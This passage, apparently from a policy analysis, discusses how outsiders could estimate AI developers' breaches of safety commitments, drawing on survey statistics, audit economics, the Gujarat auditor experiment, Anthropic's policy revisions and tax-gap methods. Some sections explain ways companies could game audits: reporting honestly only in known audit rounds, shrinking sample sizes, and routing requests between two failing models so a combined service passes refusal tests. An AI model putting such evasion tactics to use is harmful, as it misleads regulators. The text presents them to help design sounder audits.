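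In the example with 22 large and 40 smaller models, the estimated chance of being tested is 20/22, or 91%, for large models and 5/40, or 12.5%, for smaller ones. Each tested large model therefore counts as 1.1 models and each tested smaller one as 8. If both crossings are in large models, the estimate is 2.2 crossings, or about 4% of all models. If one is in a large model and the other in a smaller one, the estimate is more than four times as high, at 9.1 crossings, or 15%.

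Weights become extreme when a model's chance of being tested is close to zero. *A framework for causal inference* (2020), on medical studies, distinguishes gaps that arise by chance from structural ones. If AISI happened to be too busy in March to test a certain kind of model, similar models tested in April could represent it. But the gap is structural if a developer would never show its internal models to anyone, and no weight can represent those models. Chen and colleagues assume that every case has some chance of selection, so they don't address structural gaps.

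They also assume that cases enter the sample independently, but AI models often don't. A company may adopt one testing policy for all its models, and the White House request affected several models from two companies at once.

The most doubtful assumption is that, among models with the same recorded characteristics, the decision to test a model is unrelated to whether it crossed the threshold. A developer usually knows results from its own tests that outsiders don't. If it withholds the two large models because they did alarmingly well on biology tests, weighting still treats them like the 20 it submitted. *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates* warns that researchers can't check this assumption from the data.

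Chen and colleagues combine the weights with predictions, which gives some protection against other errors. An outsider would use compute and public benchmark scores to predict which untested models had crossed the threshold, then correct the predictions using the weighted test results. The combined estimate can be accurate as long as either the weights or the predictions are right. But both rely on the developer having no relevant private information, so combining them doesn't help when a developer hides its worst results.

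### Heckman's two-equation correction

The economist James Heckman developed a method in the 1970s for cases where people select themselves for reasons that researchers can't observe. It has one equation for whether a case enters the sample and another for the result. For AI models, the result could be a score on a test of dangerous capability:

a model gets a test if *aW* + *u* > 0

capability score = *bX* + *e*

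*X* stands for characteristics that predict capability, such as compute. *W* contains those characteristics and at least one factor that affects only whether a model is tested. The method estimates *a* and *b*. *u* and *e* contain everything else, including what the developer privately knows. If developers tend to hold back models that are stronger than they look, *u* and *e* are negatively correlated.

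That correlation distorts the average score of the tested models:

average score among tested models = *bX* + *ρσλ*, where *λ* = *φ*(*aW*) / *Φ*(*aW*)

The correction term is *ρσλ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between *u* and *e*, and *σ* is the typical size of *e*. The ratio *λ* is *φ*(*aW*)/*Φ*(*aW*), where *Φ*(*aW*) is the chance that a model is tested, based on a normal distribution, and *φ*(*aW*) is the height of the normal curve at *aW*. *λ* is about 0.2 for models with a 90% chance of a test and about 1.0 for models with a 40% chance, so the correction is larger when developers submit fewer models.

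A researcher estimates the first equation from all the models on the list, calculates *λ* for each tested model and includes it when fitting the second equation. Suppose similar models come out every month, but evaluators test 90% of them in well-staffed months and 40% in understaffed ones. The tested models average 59 points in the well-staffed months and 55 in the understaffed ones. If developers use the scarce testing places for the models they worry about least, the four-point drop shows how strongly they select. The equations then give an average of about 60 for all the models, so the ones that developers held back in the understaffed months must have averaged about 63.

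This works only if evaluators' capacity affects testing but not capability. HIV researchers have used the interviewer's identity in the same way. Some interviewers are better at persuading people to take a test, and the survey's organizers usually decide who interviews whom. *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates* treats the interviewer as plausibly unrelated to a person's HIV status. Without a factor like the interviewer, the correction depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the bell curve.

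Evaluator capacity is less convincing than it first appears. Evaluators are busiest when several companies release new models, and those models may be more dangerous than usual. When time is short, evaluators also prioritize the models that worry them most. Worse, rushed testers may fail to draw out a model's full abilities. In the example, that alone could explain why scores fell from 59 to 55, and the correction would then imply hidden dangerous models that don't exist.

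The White House request is another candidate, because it paused British tests for a few weeks for reasons outside the companies' control. But it affected only a handful of models, and officials wanted to see new frontier models first, so the pause was related to capability.

Even with much better data, the estimate depends on the choice of equations. *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design* reports several estimates of HIV prevalence among women from the same survey. Among those who agreed to a test, 27% were HIV positive, with a margin of about one percentage point. Filling in the missing results from recorded characteristics raised this only to 28%. Heckman-type models gave estimates between 33% and 39%. With a gift voucher as the factor affecting participation, the estimate was 33% under the usual bell-curve assumption and 39% under a different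 one. The 95% range for the 33% estimate was 23% to 42%.

The margin of one point implies that thousands of women took part. An outsider studying AI has only 62 undeclared models and 2 confirmed crossings to work with. Perhaps ten developers make most of the models that could plausibly have crossed. If each developer follows one policy on outside testing, the data contain about ten independent decisions, and a change of policy at one large company could reverse the sign of the estimated correlation.

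Motives also differ between companies and over time. One developer may refuse tests to hide a problem, another to protect trade secrets, and a third because its government asked it to. Heckman's method summarizes all of these with a single correlation. Anthropic could have refused for any of these reasons, and adding its refusal to the data as one more untested model wouldn't reveal which.

### When silence is bad news

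There is an older argument that outsiders should assume the worst. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, buyers should treat a seller's silence about quality as a sign of poor quality.

Suppose four developers know that the chances that their models have crossed a threshold are 0%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and each can prove its figure. If all of them stay silent, outsiders assume the average, 15%. The developers at 0% and 10% can improve their reputations by publishing, so they do. The average for the two silent developers is then 25%, so the developer at 20% also gains by publishing. The developer at 30% has nothing to gain by publishing, but outsiders can infer its figure from its silence.

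If we apply the argument to the invented example, we treat all 37 untested models as having crossed, which gives the worst-case upper limit of 39 in 62, or 63%. Assuming that none of them crossed gives 2 in 62, or 3%, and leaving them out gives 2 in 25, or 8%.

The argument assumes, among other things, that developers know how dangerous their models are. Often they know only roughly. OpenAI, for example, couldn't rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the company's cybersecurity threshold.

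Developers must also be able to prove their claims, and outsiders must be able to recognize false ones. A careful outside test comes close to meeting these conditions, but a company's own statement that its model is safe does not.

Developers must be able to provide proof without much expense or risk. Even a limited outside audit may cost several hundred thousand dollars, and testers may learn trade secrets. A developer with a harmless model could reasonably decide that a test isn't worth it, particularly if it sells few products and nobody is asking for proof.

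Everyone must agree on what counts as good news. Regulators may be relieved when a model falls below a threshold, but investors and customers may prefer a more capable one. Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, which investors may not see as a weakness.

Outsiders also have to penalize those who don't publish results. Most New York employers posted no bias audits, and the few published results looked suspiciously good. That fits the idea that employers with good results publish first, but the others didn't follow, probably because they faced little pressure to.

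Null compliance most clearly violates the premise that outsiders know the silent party has something to disclose, so a developer's silence looks the same whether its model is harmless or dangerous. The developer of a harmless model also has little reason to prove that it is harmless, because outsiders already expect many models to be out of scope.

The lack of a test is still somewhat informative when innocent explanations are scarce. Suppose an outsider establishes that 30 of the 37 untested models had an unrelated reason for missing a test, such as a full evaluator schedule or a government request. If those models crossed at the same 8% rate as tested ones, about 2.4 of them crossed. Adding the 2 tested models that crossed and assuming that the other 7 untested models all did gives 11.4 crossings, or 18%. That assumption is still harsh, but finding out why tests didn't happen cuts the highest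 plausible estimate from 63% to 18%.

Governments could remove some of developers' excuses for not having their models tested. If AISI offered every listed model a free and confidential test, and evaluators could test them all, a developer could no longer cite cost or a full schedule. It could still cite security or pressure from its own government. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote on X after the Mythos 5.1 decision that an institute relying on developers to volunteer "has no teeth" and called for compulsory tests, according to The Next Web. If tests were compulsory, it would matter much less how a missing test is interpreted, since its absence would itself be a breach.

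### Matching the method to the evidence

| Evidence | Suitable method | What an outsider can report |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases from complaints, leaks and incidents | A count with duplicates removed | A minimum number of breaches |
| Voluntary tests, with unknown reasons for testing | Worst-case bounds, then stated limits on how far untested models differ | A range for each assumption |
| Tests that evaluators assigned using recorded characteristics | Weighting | An estimate for models that had a real chance of a test |
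| Several years of tests, with access varying for outside reasons | Heckman's correction | Several estimates from different versions of the equations |
| Refusals of a free, confidential test | The Grossman–Milgrom argument | A priority for investigation, not a confirmed breach |

Only the methods in the first two rows suit the current public evidence on AI developers. In the invented example, the 25 voluntary tests put the share of models that crossed between 3% and 63%, while 20 random audits put it between 5% and 34%. A regulator could also combine voluntary tests with random audits by drawing its sample from the 37 models that developers hadn't submitted. If it audited 10 of these and found no crossings, at most 8 of the 37 could have crossed, with 95% confidence and assuming the auditors miss nothing. Adding the 2 known crossings would give an upper limit of 10 in 62, or 16%.

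## How developers may respond to being measured

An audit programme can change the behaviour a regulator wants to measure. Developers may start keeping promises they would otherwise have broken, or find ways to look compliant without changing much. Their choice depends partly on what they stand to gain and lose.

### When a penalty is large enough

Economists call this problem an inspection game. Write *V* for what a developer gains from a breach, *L* for the penalty and *p* for the probability of getting caught. If a developer that gets caught loses the gain and also pays the penalty, then

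expected gain from a breach = (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*

A developer that weighs only these amounts will comply when the result is zero or less, which means

*p* ≥ *V* / (*V* + *L*)

In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) derive a fuller version that includes the cost of preparing an honest or a misleading report. They tested their audit scheme only on financial traders simulated with a language model, so their results are weak evidence about how a company would respond to a fine.

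California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Suppose that skipping a safeguard lets a developer release a model early and earn an extra $50 million (an invented figure), which it would lose if caught. To deter the breach, the chance of getting caught would have to be at least 50/51, or 98%. The audit in the invented example covers 20 of the 62 known undeclared models and catches 60% of the crossings it examines, so an undeclared crossing has about a 19% chance of discovery. With that chance, the fine would have to be about $208 million to deter the breach.

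Even that calculation overstates how well a fine deters, because a developer may keep the profits from an early release after it gets caught. If it does, it complies only when *pL* is at least as large as *V*, so a $1 million fine could not deter a breach worth $50 million to the developer, even if detection were certain. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover is a stronger deterrent. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, it would be $600 million, and by the first formula, a detection probability of only about 8% would be enough to deter the same breach.

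Damage to a developer's reputation could matter much more than a fine for a breach, especially if the company sells shares. The Irish Times' *Will Anthropic’s $2tn IPO make AI safer or more dangerous?* (2026) points out that investor demands could conflict with safety warnings from inside the industry. At a valuation of $2 trillion, a 0.01% fall would cost shareholders $200 million, about the penalty that the example requires. But a delayed release could cost far more than $50 million. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would remain if the company missed a revenue target.

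Legal liability also adds to *L*. If a model caused serious harm, evidence that the developer had ignored its own framework would probably help the plaintiffs. But the developer has to multiply any damages by the chance that harm occurs and that someone traces it to the model, so liability may add little for a breach that seems unlikely to hurt anyone.

Staff can raise both *L* and *p*, because they may resign over a breach or report it. Anthropic (2026) describes an internal policy, updated that February, that gives employees more channels for reporting breaches of its scaling policy and lets them make informal inquiries. But since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has required the company to share fully unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who have regular clearance. Anthropic wants to protect highly sensitive information as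 it grows, but the change may leave fewer people in a position to notice a problem.

Audits that are too rare to deter anyone can still measure the breach rate. If developers ignore a small programme, its random sample shows how they normally behave. If the programme does deter them, the sample shows how they behave under audit, and the earlier rate may have been higher. A regulator could estimate that earlier rate by auditing a random sample of models released before it announced the programme, since developers could no longer change what they had done. This would work only if they had kept the weights and records.

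### Staying just under a threshold

California's heaviest duties begin above 10^26 training operations and $500 million in yearly revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a concern that companies will stay just below these limits. Some developers probably do have to decide whether to cross the compute limit. Although the article says that no existing model came close to 10^26 operations, Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4 ranged from half to twice that number.

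If they stay below it deliberately, there should be unusually many models just under the threshold and unusually few just over it. Economists call this bunching. To test for it, a researcher sorts models into ranges by training compute, leaves out the ranges closest to the threshold and fits a smooth curve to the rest. The curve predicts how many models would be near the threshold if the law had no effect, and

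excess models = number observed just below the threshold − number predicted there

Suppose the curve predicts 4 models between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations and the researcher finds 9, an excess of 5. If counts vary at random around the curve, a count of 9 or more would occur only about 2% of the time. The researcher should also check whether the cluster existed before SB 53, because developers with similar chips and budgets might train models of similar size regardless of the law.

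Outsiders' estimates of compute are too rough for this test, because those based on benchmark scores are typically off by a factor of about two. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could easily appear as 4 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26, which would make any cluster harder to see. The test needs figures from developers, preferably confirmed by cloud providers' records. There are too few companies to fit a curve for the revenue limit, so a regulator would do better to check individual companies' accounts for income moved into the next year or into another company.

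The EU's Digital Services Act may be a more practical place to look for bunching. Its heaviest duties apply to online platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Platforms count their own users and publish the figures, so a researcher could test whether more of them than expected report just under 45 million.

Bunching can be legal. A developer that trains a smaller model stays outside the law's scope, and its model counts in neither the numerator nor the denominator of the non-compliance rate. The model could still be dangerous, because better training methods can make up for less compute. But a developer that trains a larger model and underreports its compute has broken the law. The cluster looks the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a second measurement that the developer doesn't control.

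### What happened when auditors became independent

Economists had such a second measurement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories must submit a yearly environmental audit. The factories chose and paid their own auditors. The average fee, about 24,000 rupees, was less than it cost to measure the pollution properly, so some auditors presumably did not take all the readings they reported.

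*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different arrangement, run with the state regulator. The researchers randomly put about half of 473 factories in two industrial regions into a reformed system for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings during unannounced visits. In the second year, the researchers paid auditors more if their readings were closer to the engineers' readings.

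Among factories still under the old system, which let them choose their own auditors, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit and that 73% were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The engineers found 59% over the limit and only 19% in that range. If factories had been controlling their pollution to stay just within the limit, the engineers' readings would have clustered there too.

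Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report false compliance. Some auditors worked for factories in both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully in the reformed one, so hiring more honest people doesn't fully explain the improvement. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

The inspection game helps explain why. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity, and it reserved the harshest penalties for factories far above the pollution limits. Honest audits made violators more likely to be caught, and the penalties were already large enough to deter them. Better audits of AI developers might improve reporting just as much but change conduct less where the penalty is a $1 million fine.

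The experiment is a warning for Illinois, where auditors who want a developer's business next year will have a reason to be lenient despite the state's independence rules. Gujarat also had safeguards on paper. It could strip dishonest auditors of their licences, and it barred audit firms from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they can't tell how much each part contributed. The second year's results suggest that paying auditors for accuracy helped, but they didn't randomize that part separately. Measuring a chemical in a chimney is also easier than judging whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a second AI audit might lead to an argument instead of the number a backcheck provides. 3ie, which funds impact evaluations and supported the study, reported that Gujarat's regulator was changing its rules to make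 audits independent.

### Rewriting the promise

AI developers can rewrite their safety frameworks, unlike factories, which can't rewrite pollution limits. Zhu found that when developers changed their commitments, they mostly weakened, removed or moved them. Anthropic's changes are relatively easy to assess because it publishes a changelog with reasons.

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which applies to models that could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. The standard had excluded only attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that dangerous users were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to obtain a stolen copy, and that few employees would be capable of stealing one. The company put ASL-3 into effect for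 the first time that month. The timing fits two explanations. Anthropic may have removed a requirement it couldn't meet, or it may have examined the requirement closely only when it was about to apply.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and moved the most demanding safeguards into the recommendations.

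When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it gave three reasons: thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. It said it could have defined those safeguards so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition".

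Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy openly, and its reputation suffered somewhat. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the old policy had clearly presented itself as unconditional, so making it depend on other companies was a massive change. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. A developer might avoid such criticism by quietly ignoring the old text instead of revising it.

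The new policy keeps some commitments to delay, but they depend on new scope decisions. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that all competitors that will soon have one can make a strong case for their own safety. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. If it doesn't delay a model, an outsider won't know whether it broke the commitment or decided that the commitment didn't apply.

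Other changes made the policy stricter or more open. Version 3.0 introduced regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances, and an April update let the company's oversight trust request such a review. In July, Anthropic specified that its threshold for automated AI research would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up progress but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed because of other factors. Although this ruled out one way of meeting the threshold, Zinner reported that Anthropic announced in November that it had met it, which a developer determined to avoid the threshold would be unlikely to do.

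An outsider can separate changes in conduct from changes in wording by scoring the same conduct against both the old and new text. In 2024, Anthropic admitted finishing a round of safety tests three days after its three-month interval had ended. It then extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one had led to rushed testing. The table combines this real case with hypothetical ones based on later revisions.

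| Conduct | Old text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic finishes tests three days after three months are up (2024) | Breach | Compliant |
| Security can't stop a sophisticated insider with no link to a state (hypothetical) | Breach | Compliant since May 2025 |
| Adequate safeguards aren't ready, and reckless rivals are close behind (hypothetical) | Duty to pause | No duty to pause since February 2026 |
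| AI doubles researchers' productivity but not the pace of AI progress (hypothetical) | Threshold crossed, on one reading | Not crossed since April 2026 |

The text in force at the time still determines whether a developer committed a breach, while the second score is for comparing years. In the invented example, 13 of the 40 models subject to the duty are in breach, a rate of 33%. Suppose developers behave identically the next year but redefine their thresholds so that 8 of the 10 undeclared crossings no longer count. Under the new text, there are 5 breaches among 32 models, or 16%. Under the old text, the rate is still 33%, so the whole apparent improvement comes from the redefined thresholds.

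This requires someone to keep the old texts. Anthropic posts every version of its policy. By May 2026, it had published marked-up comparisons for four of the seven updates, but not for the February rewrite. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also keeps the original wording and target dates of goals that the company has since completed or changed. If a developer doesn't keep its old versions public, a watchdog can save a copy of the framework whenever a new model comes out.

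### Preparing only what auditors examine

A developer can also leave its framework unchanged and concentrate its compliance efforts on the parts of its business that auditors are likely to examine. The gap elsewhere could be large. Anthropic left biological weapons filters off for contractors, and The Next Web put the number of unfiltered exchanges at 133 million. An auditor who tested only the public products might have found every filter working. Such a gap can arise by accident, but a developer that knew what auditors would test could also create one deliberately.

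If developers are adjusting their behavior to the audit, breach rates would be higher in areas that auditors rarely select, or repairs would surge just after developers learn which models are in the sample. A regulator can look for both signs if it requires developers to preserve logs and has auditors check a few of the areas they rarely select.

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a performance figure in each of 12 rounds, while an auditor checks 4 of them. If the company knows which 4, it can report honestly in those rounds and exaggerate by 5 percentage points in the other 8 without ever being caught.

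When the auditor picked the rounds at random and kept them secret, the result reversed. A company that exaggerated in every round was caught in all 30 runs of the simulation. So was a company that guessed which 4 rounds would be audited and reported honestly only in those. The second result is unsurprising, because the company would escape only by guessing all 4 rounds correctly, and there are 495 possible combinations.

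Secrecy doesn't stop a company from weakening the evidence it provides. In the simulation, the auditor allows for random error and flags a report only when

|reported figure − true figure| > 1.96 × √(*m*(1 − *m*) / *n*)

*m* is the reported figure, as a fraction, and *n* is the number of cases behind it. When *m* is 0.5 and *n* is 1,000, the allowance is about 3 percentage points, so the auditor catches a 5-point exaggeration. When *n* is 100, the allowance is nearly 10 points, and the same exaggeration passes even if the auditor checks every round. An AI developer could similarly widen the allowance by testing a safeguard on 100 dangerous requests instead of 1,000. Requiring at least 500 cases exposed this tactic at the first audit, but would also flag an honest company that had only 100 cases to report.

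Burnat and Davidson prove that any fixed audit schedule relying only on this error allowance leaves room for one of the two tricks when the exaggeration is of a certain size. The company in their simulation follows a script and doesn't weigh costs or learn from experience. The simulated auditor knows the true figure, which no auditor of AI developers does. The simulation therefore identifies weaknesses in audit rules but doesn't estimate how many companies exploit them.

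### Combining bad models to pass a test

A badly designed rule can let a developer pass without improving anything, even if auditors apply it perfectly. Suppose a regulator requires a service to refuse at least 90% of dangerous biology requests and 90% of dangerous hacking requests. One model refuses 100% of the biology requests but only 84% of the hacking requests, and another does the reverse. Both models fail. If the developer sends half of all requests to each model at random, the combined service refuses 92% of each kind and passes.

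In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) prove when a regulator can avoid this. In their model, each company pays a fee to enter a market and receives a licence that lets it earn more when its test results are better. The regulator wants every non-compliant company to expect a loss and stay out, and every compliant one to expect a profit and enter. They show that such licences exist only if any random mixture of non-compliant systems also counts as non-compliant and a technical condition about borderline cases holds. Checklists that fail a company for missing any single item usually violate the mixture requirement.

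A regulator can fix such a rule by banning the mixtures too, but this will exclude some companies that meet the original standard. It could instead base the requirement on a weighted average of the results, but then a very good score in biology could make up for a poor one in hacking. Auditors with deeper access could test each underlying model separately, but the paper doesn't consider this option because the regulator in its setup sees only the service's outputs.

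In one experiment, Singh and colleagues used image classifiers that had to tell land birds from waterbirds. The non-compliant classifier relied too much on the picture's background. With an entry fee of 15 and maximum earnings of 250, it couldn't earn back its fee, while the compliant classifier's earnings reached the maximum as the tests accumulated. This result requires a test that passes non-compliant systems at most 15/250, or 6%, of the time.

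The proof assumes that companies know how their systems will perform and stay out of the market when they expect to lose money. It also assumes that every company needs a licence to operate. A developer that can decide for itself that its model is out of scope would never have to apply for one.

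## Adding the parts into one estimate, as tax authorities do

After auditing a sample of models, correcting for missed breaches and estimating the number of unlisted models, an outsider still has to combine the results. Tax authorities do this when they calculate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time.

### How the IRS builds its figure

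IRS (2024) projected a US tax gap of $696 billion for 2022, about 15% of the tax owed. The gap has three parts, each with a rough equivalent in AI.

| Part of the tax gap | 2022 projection | Main source of evidence | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-filing: tax unpaid by people who don't file on time | $63 billion (9%) | Tax records and reports from employers and banks | Unlisted models |
| Underreporting: tax understated on returns filed on time | $539 billion (77%) | Random audits, scaled up for what auditors miss | Undeclared crossings |
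| Underpayment: tax reported on time but not paid on time | $94 billion (14%) | The IRS's own accounts | Unmet duties |

The IRS can add these figures because each dollar is counted in only one of them. Underreporting covers only returns filed on time, and underpayment covers only tax that those returns declared. An estimate of AI developers' breaches can avoid double counting in the same way if it puts each model in only one of three groups: declared, known but undeclared, or unlisted.

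The parts of the tax gap correspond only loosely to the parts of AI noncompliance. Underpayment is the easiest part of the tax gap to measure because the IRS knows what each taxpayer reported and paid, but finding a duty that a developer hasn't met takes an audit. Everyone counted in the non-filing figure owes tax, whereas a model that a developer didn't list may not have crossed any threshold.

Keeping the parts separate also helps a regulator decide what to do. Johnson suggests outreach for people who don't file, better third-party reporting or clearer rules for underreporting, and payment plans or liens for people who don't pay. An AI regulator would need outside testing if many crossings went undeclared, and inspections of safeguards if many duties went unmet.

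The IRS reports no standard errors for the tax gap because it estimates the parts with different methods, so its $696 billion total has no margin of error. For non-filing, the agency can at least compare two methods. According to the IRS methodology, estimates based on administrative data have been consistently similar to those based on linked census data.

The IRS's estimate omits some parts, such as tax owed by corporations that never file. GAO notes that the IRS also deliberately leaves out tax on illegal activities, because the government aims to stop those activities rather than tax them. The total is therefore the same as if each missing part had been estimated at zero.

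The 2022 figure is also a projection. The IRS took compliance rates from audits of 2014–2016 returns and applied them to 2022 incomes. It then reported that voluntary compliance had stayed at 85% and attributed the gap's growth to the economy rather than to changes in taxpayers' behaviour. But the method assumes that behaviour hasn't changed, so it could hardly have detected a change.

### Britain's random enquiries

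The annual estimate by HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, is published in *Tax gaps* (2026), which puts the gap for 2024–25 at £59.2 billion, or 6.4% of the tax due. This isn't directly comparable with the American 15%, because HMRC deducts money it recovers through enforcement. The report's corporation tax chapter starts with a gross gap of £23.5 billion, subtracts £3.1 billion recovered, and adds £0.7 billion that companies declared but didn't pay, which leaves £21.0 billion after rounding. The IRS also publishes a net figure, which was $606 billion for 2022, or about 13% of the tax owed.

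An AI regulator could publish both gross and net rates, with the net rate leaving out breaches that developers later corrected. The gross rate matters more for AI because, although a company can pay late tax with interest, a safeguard switched on in June doesn't protect anyone from what happened in May.

For value added tax, HMRC works from the top down. It uses outside data on consumption to calculate how much tax businesses should have paid, then subtracts what they did pay. AI has no equivalent of national consumption data for estimating how many models should have crossed a threshold.

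Small companies' corporation tax is a better template, because HMRC estimates it from random audits, which it calls random enquiries. It estimates that small companies failed to pay £17.3 billion in 2024–25, or 44.6% of what they owed. Neidle (2026), in *Cash is our preferred method of payment*, points out that this rests on only about 330 audits a year. HMRC's 95% interval runs from £10.9 billion to £28.3 billion, so it is as wide as the estimate itself. (The campaign group TaxWatch gives bounds of £9 billion to £23 billion in TaxWatch's *Not just vape shops* (2026), without explaining the difference.)

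The precision of HMRC's estimate depends much more on the number of audits than on the percentage of companies audited. Its sample of 337 is about as precise for millions of companies as it would be for a hundred thousand. Canada uses 4,500 audits for its equivalent estimate, which should make its range less than a third as wide if the amounts vary about as much. TaxWatch complains that HMRC audits only 0.007% of Britain's 5.1 million small businesses, but that percentage is also a little misleading, since only about two million small companies have to file a corporation tax return.

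Neidle also converts the British interval into percentages, saying that small companies fail to pay between 28% and 72% of the tax they owe. Dividing each end of the interval by £38.7 billion, HMRC's central estimate of the tax due, gives similar figures. But the tax due includes the unpaid tax, so it should change with the gap. If the tax due is instead each end of the interval plus the £21.4 billion that HMRC expects to receive, the range narrows to about 34% to 57%. Undeclared crossings likewise belong in both the numerator and the denominator of the non-compliance rate.

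Where HMRC has no direct measurements, it sometimes uses a rate from a similar group. In *Tax gaps* (2024), for example, it assumed that large partnerships put about the same share of their tax at risk as other taxpayers who file their own returns. It rated the uncertainty of the result "very high", as it did for its estimate for "ghosts", who declare no income at all. It rated its estimate for "moonlighters", who declare a job but hide a second income, as slightly less uncertain. A developer that releases some models and conceals another is more like a moonlighter than a ghost, because the regulator at least knows which developer to examine.

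HMRC now gives every part of the tax gap an uncertainty rating. In the 2026 edition, 51% of the total is rated medium, 35% high and 14% very high. The share rated high was 8% a year earlier, and rose because HMRC gave its estimate for small companies a worse rating. A rating is cruder than an interval, but it covers weak data and doubtful assumptions as well as sampling error.

The British figures also show how much a first estimate can change. According to HMRC's *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026), the estimated tax gap for 2022–23 was 4.8% in the 2024 edition, 5.7% in the 2025 edition and 6.6% in the 2026 edition. One reason is that HMRC projects the latest years from older audits and replaces the projections as new audits finish. Tax Adviser's *Tax gap up* (2026) reports that this was the third year in a row of large upward revisions.

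Better auditing can raise measured non-compliance even when behaviour hasn't changed. The measured share of small companies that understated their corporation tax rose from 20% in 2018–19 to 55% in 2022–23. HMRC says this partly reflects improvements in how it carries out and records its checks, and that it can't reliably separate their effect from a real change in compliance. An AI regulator whose auditors get better at drawing out models' abilities would have the same problem, unless it kept retesting some old models.

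### Finishing the invented example

If all 30 declared models in the invented example have published safety reports, a count of disclosures would show perfect compliance among them. A careful reading of the public record would show 3 unmet duties, or 10%, but the audits give a very different result.

| Group (invented example) | Models | Audit result | Estimated breaches | Estimated models subject to the duty |
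|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | 30 | 2 of 10, with 80% detection | 7.5 | 30 |
| Known but undeclared | 62 | 3 of 20, with 60% detection | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Unlisted | 8 | None; the 25% rate borrowed from the row above | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | | 25 | 47.5 |

The non-compliance rate is 25 / 47.5, or 53%. If none of the 8 unlisted models has crossed a threshold, the rate is 23 / 45.5, or 51%. If all 8 have, it is 31 / 53.5, or 58%. These models, which are unknown outside the companies, make little difference here because there are only 8 of them.

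The 53% depends on these assumptions:

1. All 30 declared models truly crossed a threshold, so none of the declarations was merely precautionary.
2. Every undeclared crossing breached a firm duty, and each model counts once, however many duties its developer broke.
3. There are exactly 8 unlisted models, and they cross at the same rate as the known undeclared ones.
4. Auditors drew both samples at random, no developer refused, and the audits didn't change what developers had done.
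5. Auditors catch exactly 60% of crossings and 80% of unmet duties, whatever the model, and never raise a false alarm.
6. The samples happened to be representative.

The last assumption is the least safe. At these detection rates, there could be anywhere from 5 to 37 crossings among the known undeclared models and from 3 to 19 unmet duties among the declared ones.

Varying one part at a time shows how this affects the final rate. With unmet duties held at 7.5, the rate would be 37% with 5 crossings and 69% with 37. The estimate for unlisted models also changes, because it uses the known models' rate. With crossings held at 15.5, the final rate would be 43% with 3 unmet duties and 77% with 19.

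Taking the lowest figures together gives 24% and taking the highest gives 85%, but both samples would have to be far off in the same direction to reach either. Since the draws are independent, a common approximation is to square the two distances from the central estimate, add them and take the square root. The distances below the estimate are about 16 and 9 points, which combine to 18. The distances above it are 16 and 24, which combine to 29. The approximate 95% range is therefore 34% to 82%.

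That range is 48 points wide, compared with 7 points for the question of whether the 8 unlisted models crossed. Other assumptions fall in between:

| What changes (invented example) | Non-compliance rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% |
| None or all of the 8 unlisted models crossed | 51% to 58% |
| Anywhere from 0 to 18 unlisted models exist, and any share of them crossed | 51% to 65% |
| 6 of the declared models were precautionary and are left out | 46% to 60% |
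| Auditors catch between 36% and 81% of crossings | 48% to 62% |
| Auditors wrongly flag 5% of undeclared models that haven't crossed | 47% |
| The luck of the draw in both samples | 34% to 82% |

Each row changes only one thing, so the true uncertainty is wider than any single row shows. Neidle's estimate for all small-business taxes has the same limitation. It carries the corporation tax interval through to the total, which gives £30 billion to £48 billion, but holds the other taxes at their central values. Neidle says this probably understates the width.

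The denominator also matters here. If an outsider varied the number of crossings but kept the number of models subject to the duty at 47.5, the upper limit would be 49.3 breaches in 47.5 models, or 104%.

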